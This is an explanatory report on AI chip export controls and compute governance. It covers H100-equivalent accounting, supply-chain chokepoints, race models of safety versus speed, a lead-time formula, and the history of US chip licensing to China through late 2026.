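# Export controls and compute governance as limits on unconstrained AI competitors

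## Approval-bound developers, unconstrained competitors and computing power

Export controls on AI chips are government rules about which foreign buyers may obtain the processors that train and run AI. Compute governance more broadly covers any rule that steers AI development through those processors or the data centers that house them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and most of the evidence on whether a government can slow an AI developer by limiting its computing power comes from that one case.

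A developer that must wait for approval to release a model can lose its lead to a competitor that needs none. Suppose a company finishes a new model in January, but a law or an agreement requires it to get approval from a regulator, an outside auditor and a partner government, which takes six months. A rival that needs no approval is four months behind, so it releases an equally capable model in May and has the market to itself for two months before the company can release in July. If the rival had been ten months behind, the company would still have released its model four months earlier than the rival.

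An approval-bound developer is an AI developer that may train or deploy a system only after one or more other parties have agreed. An unconstrained competitor is a developer that needs no such agreement, whatever its country. An American start-up that needs no one's approval is therefore an unconstrained competitor, while a Chinese company that needs a regulator's consent before release is approval-bound. US chip controls sort developers by country, so findings about Chinese companies may not apply to unconstrained competitors in general.

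### Compute and how to count it

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power (compute) and people who know how to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute to an engine that runs on data. At the leading AI companies whose costs can be broken down, compute takes up between 54% and 62% of the budget, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public data on AI hardware.

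The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that size when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs roughly 2 × 10^15 operations per second at its peak on 8-bit numbers. Ten thousand H100s at peak speed would take about 58 days to complete a run of 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely sustain their peak.

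Training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Inference is every later use of the finished model, such as answering a user's question. A single answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, and Sastry and colleagues put the hardware for one running copy of a model at perhaps a few dozen chips. But answering millions of users takes a lot of computing power in total. They judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, and cited an estimate by Amazon's cloud business of 90% for its own workload. Experiments with new methods take a further share.

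A developer that is short of chips may therefore be unable to train a frontier model (one of the strongest of its day), or may train one but lack the capacity to serve many customers. Someone who has obtained a finished model from elsewhere needs far fewer chips to run a copy.

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than units. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. Slower chips count for less than one H100e each. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) converts the roughly 600,000 Ascend 910C chips it attributes to Huawei for 2025 to about 460,000 H100e. The world total had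 passed 15 million H100e when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

H100e compares chips by their specifications on paper, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so the two can differ widely. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The chip counts are also estimates, and the top of a typical 90% interval is about twice the bottom. An apparent tenfold difference in H100e between two developers is therefore informative, but a difference of a fifth probably isn't.

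### Why chips are easier to govern than data, talent or code

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, think tanks and universities, argue that compute is practical to regulate because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a handful of companies dominate its supply chain.

Large data centers are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and a large data center needs permits, a power allocation and up to several billion dollars. An operator could still hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not show which computations a data center runs.

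Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever controls it can keep others from using it. A developer must either possess a chip or rent time on it, and the chip's holder can shut a user out by disconnecting the network or the power. Two developers also cannot use the same computing power at the same moment. Algorithms are harder to restrict, since anyone can copy a published paper at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

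*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that the location of an AI supercomputer does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely through cloud services. A government may therefore know where all the chips are without knowing which developers are training models on them. Because developers can rent compute, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the compute they use separately from the compute they own.

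Quantifying compute mostly means counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Talent has no comparable measure. Citation counts, for instance, vary by field and favor older researchers.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input and the resulting trained model as follows. These ratings are their judgments, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
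|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

A trained model is a file, so once it exists, control over chips gives much less control over who has it. Compute governance also weakens over time, because each year developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability and each dollar buys more operations. If developers learn to split one training run across many small data centers, large sites will also become a less reliable guide to who is training what.

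### From chip design to data center

The supply chain for AI chips begins with designers, the largest of which is Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Most designers own no chip factory, so they send their plans to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC in Taiwan is the foundry for nearly all leading-edge AI chips.

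TSMC in turn depends on machines it cannot build. The most complex is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies an AI processor with data and is the most expensive part of the finished chip. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package.

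Server makers mount the packaged chips alongside ordinary processors, storage and network equipment, and data center operators provide the building, cooling and electricity. All of this adds substantially to the cost, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* excludes it from its estimate of roughly $53 billion for the components in four designers' chips in 2025.

A shortage at any link in the chip supply chain limits the whole supply. Packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, and by late 2025 memory had perhaps become the tightest constraint. A government can use the same chokepoints to restrict a rival, which cannot quickly build its own equivalents. EUV machines, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A separate supply chain is still possible at a smaller scale. Huawei turned to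 one after US controls restricted its access to TSMC, and its Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips in Epoch AI's count for 2025.

### Export controls and other rules that work through chips

Export controls determine who abroad may receive chips or the equipment to make them. They are one part of compute governance, which also includes many measures unrelated to trade. A law can use the size of a training run to decide which models need extra scrutiny, as Executive Order 14110 did and the EU's AI Act does. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What Role Can Compute Play in AI Governance* describes this use of compute. Governments can also subsidize computing time for academics or require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

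One proposal would build the approval duty into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe AI chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had signed it cryptographically, with "votes" and "vetoes" divided among regulators, auditors or an international body. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that require more than one authorized person. They call the idea speculative and warn that it could give enormous power to everyone who holds a veto. Every developer inside such a system would be approval-bound, but anyone outside it with enough chips could proceed without approval, so the supply of chips to outsiders would matter a great deal.

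The boundary between the two categories has recently become less clear. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule that extends its chip controls from physical shipments to computing power that foreign data centers provide remotely, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The rule is an export control, but it restricts computing power according to who uses a data center.

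The United States adopted these export controls on national security grounds, not to protect an approval process. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes the controls, says in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the aim is to restrict China's ability to obtain technology for modernizing its military. A later BIS press release refers to chips "critical for military advantage". The November 2026 rule likewise cites national security and foreign policy, in the passage that Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes.

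Using the controls as evidence about approval delays is therefore an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a shortage of chips holds a developer back whatever the government's motive, and delay was sometimes an explicit aim. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes one set of rules as intended to delay China's development of advanced AI. But the motive affects how the controls are designed. A policy aimed at one country's military does not limit an unconstrained competitor in California. Officials may also license a sale for trade or diplomatic reasons even though it shortens the lead an approval-bound developer relies on.

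### Three tests

Chip controls can help an approval-bound developer only if they pass three tests, and passing two of them is not enough.

The effect of export controls depends on how much they reduce the compute that rivals obtain. A ban on direct sales achieves little if the same companies can buy chips under license, smuggle them, rent them abroad or turn to a domestic manufacturer. The reduction should be measured against the compute rivals would have had without the controls, which nobody can observe directly. The number of rivals also matters, but even one well-supplied, unconstrained competitor can overtake a developer that is waiting for permission.

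Limiting rivals' compute may not keep them behind, because they may find more efficient methods or learn from a stronger model's outputs. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between a fixed level of capability, which takes less compute to reach every year, and the frontier, which has continued to require more. A rival short of chips might therefore soon match this year's best model but still be unable to train next year's.

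A developer's lead, L, is the number of months a rival would need to reach its present capability, and D is the number of months each approval takes. If the developer can train its next model while reviewers examine the last one, it still releases each model L − D months before the rival can match it. If it also needs consent before each new training run, the delays accumulate, and after n rounds the lead is L − nD, supposing both developers otherwise advance at the same pace. A ten-month lead would then survive one six-month review and disappear during the second. To preserve the lead, the controls would have to delay the rival by another six months in every round.

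## How a shortage of computing power turns into lead time

A developer with rivals close behind has a reason to skimp on safety, because they may overtake it while it spends time on precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure, and much of the later work on AI races starts from that model.

### Trading safety for speed

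In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team gives up one unit of speed for each unit of safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

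Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams, n, rises because each team is less likely to win and so loses less by making its own AI riskier.

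If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is Δ/e (again capped at 1), where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. A winner with a bigger lead therefore takes more precautions, up to that cap. Extra teams reduce safety here too, because the expected gap between the top two of n randomly drawn capabilities is μ/(n + 1).

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

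| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this example, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts corners. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and μ is large, because only weak teams then cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

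The result about the number of teams depends on all teams drawing their capability from the same range, but export controls make developers unequal. A leader that knows its rivals' capabilities responds only to the runner-up, so shutting out the fifth-placed developer would not change the leader's behavior. The model also assumes a single winner and one final choice of safety level.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, rather than choosing once, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. In one equilibrium, the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing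 is an equilibrium. When it is high, only this kind of pacing is, and in between both are possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Whether developers should know more about each other therefore depends on whether they can still react to what they learn.

Holding a rival back could also make that rival less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is limited evidence of how AI companies would behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that a longer lead only improves safety.

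### What a higher price for compute does

Chip controls work partly by making compute more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and divide it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

p = B · X_p^β  and  s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and the exponent θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A high θ means a large "safety tax", which is how much more it takes to deploy a system aligned with human values than an equally capable one that isn't.

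When the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes the world safer only if θ > α/β. Multiplying both kinds of spending by a factor k multiplies s by k^(α − θβ), so when θ is above α/β, safety rises if all developers buy less compute. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Below it, a higher compute price reduces safety because developers cut back on safety work along with everything else.

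Export controls raise the price of computing power for some developers and not for others. The closest case in the model is a subsidy for one of two developers. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the other developer can no longer compete and the favored one can spend freely on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely, even if it goes to the more safety-conscious developer, because the competitor may spend less on safety to keep up.

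The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Most of Jensen and colleagues' subsidy examples use a larger, twofold difference, and in some of those, no subsidy would have been safer. A modest handicap on rivals is therefore not obviously better than none.

Jensen and colleagues found these results by computer search over many parameter values and present them as robust observations rather than proofs. The favorable result for large subsidies also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed, and it may not hold if developers value better performance for its own sake. Developers cannot enter or leave the race in the model, so it cannot show whether expensive compute drives rivals out.

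### The lead-time formula

Neither model measures a lead in months, which would require knowing how quickly a follower's capability grows. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call the falling cost of a given capability the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance every year. Large investors reach a new capability first, and they have usually advanced further by the time smaller investors reach it.

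The delay between the two can be calculated under simple assumptions. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower and both use the same algorithms. The leader then also has R times the effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, it has grown by g^t after t years. The follower reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R, so the lead in years is

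L = ln R / ln g

An approval delay D is safe only if it is shorter than L.

As an illustration, let the follower's compute double each year while algorithmic efficiency triples, so that g = 6. A tenfold compute advantage then gives a lead of about 15 months, a threefold advantage about 7 months and a thirtyfold advantage about 23 months. Doubling is slightly slower than the growth of 2.25 times a year that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected for the whole world's AI compute through 2027. The efficiency figure is less certain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which changes the lead considerably:

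| Leader's compute advantage (R) | Efficiency grows 1.8× a year | 3× a year | 5.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 10 | 22 months | 15 months | 12 months |
| 30 | 32 months | 23 months | 17 months |

The compute advantage needed rises steeply with the delay. At g = 6, it must be more than 2.4 times for a six-month approval, 6 times for a one-year approval, and 36 times for a two-year approval.

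People often say a follower is some number of months "behind", meaning how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. This lag depends on the leader's growth rate, not the follower's. OpenAI's data center capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a leader's capacity grows at that pace and its efficiency also triples each year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. If R = 10, that leader passed the follower's present level about 13 months ago, but the follower needs 15 months to reach the leader's present level. If the leader's effective compute grows fourfold a year instead, the lag is 20 months and the time to catch up is still 15. In the second case, a leader that used the lag to judge how long it could safely delay would overestimate by five months.

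Growth rates also matter for repeated delays. If a leader grows ninefold a year and a follower sixfold, the leader could stop growing for about two months every year without losing its relative advantage. Longer annual pauses would gradually use up the lead. This estimate is probably too pessimistic if new chips keep arriving during the pause, because the leader could then resume with a larger training run.

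As a safety measure, delay shortens the leader's lead much more than extra testing does. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American compute advantage and guesses that concrete safety demands would affect the race by maybe 1% to 2%. If that means losing 2% of the leader's compute, the lead shrinks by about four days at g = 6. Six months without progress would shorten the lead as much as losing almost 60% of the leader's compute.

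### Opening or closing one supply channel

If a new source of chips multiplies the follower's compute by k, it shortens the lead by ln k / ln g years, regardless of the leader's initial advantage, R. At g = 6, doubling the follower's compute shortens the lead by 4.6 months. If R was 10, the longest safe approval delay falls from about 15 months to about 11, so a one-year approval process is no longer safe.

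Closing a channel lengthens the lead by an amount that depends on how much of the follower's compute came through it. Stopping a smuggling route that supplies 10% adds about three weeks. Stopping a channel that supplies half adds 4.6 months, and one that supplies 90% adds 15 months. These figures assume that the follower can't replace the lost chips. If it makes up half the loss by renting chips elsewhere, much of the gain disappears.

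A control can also slow the growth of the follower's compute without reducing its current stock of chips. If that compute grows by 50% a year instead of doubling, g falls from 6 to 4.5 and the lead at R = 10 rises from 15 to 18 months. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment work mainly this way, so their effect takes longer to appear.

### Where the formula can mislead

**Algorithms.** A leader with better methods has a larger advantage than its chips alone would give it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said in remarks quoted by Epoch AI that every frontier company regularly discovers improvements equivalent to having 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. At g = 6, a secret twofold improvement adds 4.6 months to the leader's lead for as long as it stays secret. A follower that makes such a discovery gains the same amount of time.

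Analysts disagree about how long secrets last. The AI Futures Project argues that they leak quickly through published papers, job changes and conversations with the models, and that this is why the large companies in both countries are within about a year of each other. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading developers were publishing much less than before. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that learns a new method on the day of release has to use it in a training run, which might take three months. The follower also has to work out which ideas succeed, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. The formula leaves out the time needed for training and experiments, so it may underestimate the lead.

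A model's capability also depends on skilled engineers and, for specialized tasks, on data that only one developer may have. The AI Futures Project doubts that a large supply of talent can make up for a shortage of compute. The group estimates from modeling that a thousandfold increase in top-level research talent would speed up progress only 25-fold, because researchers would still have to wait for compute to test their ideas. Nobody has observed such an increase, so the estimate remains untested.

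Some tasks also have a limit on useful performance. Software that reads handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute has added little since. On such tasks, the follower catches up for practical purposes even if the leader keeps its compute advantage. A follower can also copy a capability from a finished model without training its own from scratch, as a later section explains.

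A competitor can match the leader's best model and still produce less in total. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that a country with ten times the compute can employ proportionally more of them. A developer bound by approval rules might therefore lose its lead in quality but keep an advantage in scale, if those rules let it deploy.

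The R in the formula should compare two developers, but most published figures compare countries. The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Google alone had about 15%, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had barely 1%. At g = 6, the national ratio of 5 gives a lead of 11 months, while the ratio of 15 between Google and DeepSeek gives 18 months.

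A government could change this by concentrating its country's chips in one project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China pools 10% of the world's compute in a national effort, while the leading American project has 15% to 20%. The American project then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute, and the formula gives it a lead of about 3 to 5 months, close to the 3 to 6 months in the scenario. That lead is more than a year shorter than the gap between Google and DeepSeek, and China would have shortened it without adding any chips.

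In the scenario, American compute stays scattered, so much of the gap would return if both sides pooled their chips. Pooling also has a drawback, because chips in the national project cannot serve other companies' customers. Still, if a government could merge today's largest rival with its competitors, a developer would be taking a serious risk by planning a nine-month approval process around that rival alone.

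### How many developers can afford a frontier run

Compute can also limit the number of contenders, because a frontier run needs a minimum amount of it. If a run occupies 100,000 H100e, a country with 400,000 can support at most four at once, and fewer in practice because experiments and users also need chips. A follower with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer. Epoch AI puts recent frontier runs at about 100 days and the practical maximum at about nine months, so training for longer can make up for having roughly a third of the leader's chips, but not much less.

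The minimum compute needed for a frontier training run also rises. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year through 2030, when the hardware for it costs $200 billion. A developer that has just enough compute for the largest run today, and doubles its compute each year, would have only 43% of what the largest run requires next year and less than 10% in about three years.

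Epoch AI's forecast, published in May 2025, covers both fixed thresholds and the moving frontier. It counts notable models, meaning those that are state of the art, highly cited, widely used or otherwise historically significant. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first of these to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by start of 2027 | By 2030 | Models in 2030 with over 10% of the largest run's compute |
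|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

Raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP delays the growth by only about a year, and the median forecast still has more than 100 models above that threshold by 2030. One company may release several of these models, so the number of developers could be smaller. The counts also exclude unannounced models, and the forecast does not account for regulation.

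The right column matters most if the danger comes from whatever the strongest models can do. Few developers can afford a frontier run, so in that case chip controls could make a real difference by removing one or two of them. If a particular dangerous capability instead takes a fixed amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, many developers will be able to reach it within a few years, and the controls can at best delay them.

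## What the chip export rules restrict and what they license

US export rules mostly identify AI chips by performance rather than by name. If a chip exceeds certain limits, its seller needs a license from BIS before shipping it to China. This applies even if TSMC made the chip in Taiwan, because the rules also cover foreign products that depend on American technology. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit just under the limits, and BIS has repeatedly changed what it measures. Since December 2025 the United States has also licensed chips far above the limits, so China's legal supply now depends on individual approvals as well as the limits.

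### How the rules measure a chip

The rules' main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. The H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, about 989 trillion, but 989 × 16 gives the same TPP. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for data in which half the values are zero and the chip can skip them, but that figure doesn't count toward TPP.

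Since October 2023, any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a license for export to China. A seller could avoid that threshold by offering several small chips in place of one large one, so BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 faces the same restriction if its density is 5.92 or more. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it needs a license even though its TPP is below 4,800.

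A milder restriction covers data center chips somewhat below these thresholds. It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers of these chips can notify BIS in advance, and BIS can then let the sale proceed or require a license.

### Chips designed to fit under the limits

The original October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The connection matters because a large training run is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia kept its chips' arithmetic speed the same and slowed the connection. Its A800 was an A100 with the connection cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and its H800 was an H100 with the connection cut from 900 to 400.

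An H800 therefore counts as one H100e. Its slower links make large training runs less efficient, but skilled engineers can recover some of the loss by changing how they divide the work. So for about a year, the rule did little to reduce the compute that Chinese developers could buy, at least as measured by the lead-time formula.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed as a condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the rule. The change was meant to stop companies from designing products to fall just below the limits, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop*. The same update extended the restrictions to countries in the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China.

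For its next China chip, the H20, Nvidia cut most of the arithmetic speed instead. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 limit. Neither restriction therefore applied to it. The H20 counts as 0.15 H100e.

That count understates the H20's value for inference. A chip running a model has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every new piece of text it generates, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A developer with many H20s would struggle to train a frontier model but could serve a lot of users.

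In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license, citing the chip's memory and connection speeds rather than its TPP. In July the government reversed course and assured Nvidia that it would grant the licenses. Chinese authorities then raised security concerns about the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

The table uses the manufacturers' specifications, from which the TPP follows by the calculation above.

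| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | First needed a license for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | From its release |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 896 | 6,000 | From its release |
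| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | From its release |

The export rules limit the performance of each chip a rival can buy but not the number of chips below the threshold, so these chips remain an important source of compute. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the rules, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The combined list price exceeds $35 billion. If the card's TPP is below 4,800, each one is equivalent to at most 0.3 H100e, and 3 million of them to at most about 900,000 H100e. However, graphics cards are poorly suited to large training runs, and the orders may not be delivered.

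### From worldwide licensing to case-by-case sales

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. It would have exempted close allies and capped most other countries at a total TPP equal to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027, though trusted companies could have obtained more. In May 2025, days before the rule would have taken effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The administration did not formally repeal it until November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access.

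The Diffusion Rule is the closest the United States has come to limiting compute for unconstrained competitors in general. It would have subjected a developer in India or Brazil to a national cap. Without it, the controls still apply mainly to buyers with ties to China and a few other countries.

In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and faster memory. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold and almost seven times the H20's. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Trump did not agree to Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200.

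A rule in the Federal Register (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS had previously reviewed such applications with a presumption of denial, refusing a license unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, the most powerful chip the rule gives as an example. An eligible chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't design a new one to fit the limits.

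The seller has to certify that the sale will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. Its total shipments of the product to China and Macau cannot exceed 50% of its shipments to customers in the United States. The buyer has to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use. The application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

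In the United States, an independent American laboratory also has to test samples from every shipment to verify the chips' performance. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the United States on their way to China. The US government charges a 25% tariff when they enter, as The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* reports, and so earns money from each sale.

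The 50% limit is less strict than it sounds because it applies separately to each product, so AMD's sales do not use up Nvidia's allowance. The limit is based on American purchases of the same older chip, not on all the compute that American companies buy. If a company had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell half a million in China. That would be a large addition for Chinese developers, although American developers would also have newer chips.

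### What the licenses delivered

Export licensing records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish those for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000 (879,868, according to Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). BIS thus approved about a quarter of the chips requested between December 2025 and May 2026.

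An H200 counts as 1 H100e and an MI325X as about 1.3, so the approved chips are worth between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100e, depending on the mix. That is at least 1.9 times Huawei's estimated output for 2025. Several companies received approval for 75,000 chips from one supplier, and some for 75,000 from each:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Total in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
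| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | about 174,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | about 174,000 |
| Didi | 24,780 | 75,000 | about 124,000 |

The H100e totals assume that the Nvidia chips are H200s and the AMD chips are MI325Xs. If a frontier run uses 100,000 H100e, as in the earlier illustration, full delivery would have given each of these three companies enough chips for a run, on top of any it already owned. Licensing on this scale would affect the number of capable rivals as well as their total compute. However, Didi is a ride-hailing company, and having enough chips would not by itself make it a frontier developer.

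By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as Shepardson and Freifeld report. His remark also covered Hong Kong, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

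By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they might be allowed to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, with perhaps fewer than 200,000 approved in total. The officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China let in the first chips in August, case by case, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 each, according to one of CNA's sources. That is about a tenth of the chips each would need for the 100,000-H100e run.

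Two people familiar with the matter told reporters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. These chips may be waiting to enter the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a seller can complete a licensed export there while the buyer still waits for Beijing's permission to bring the chips in.

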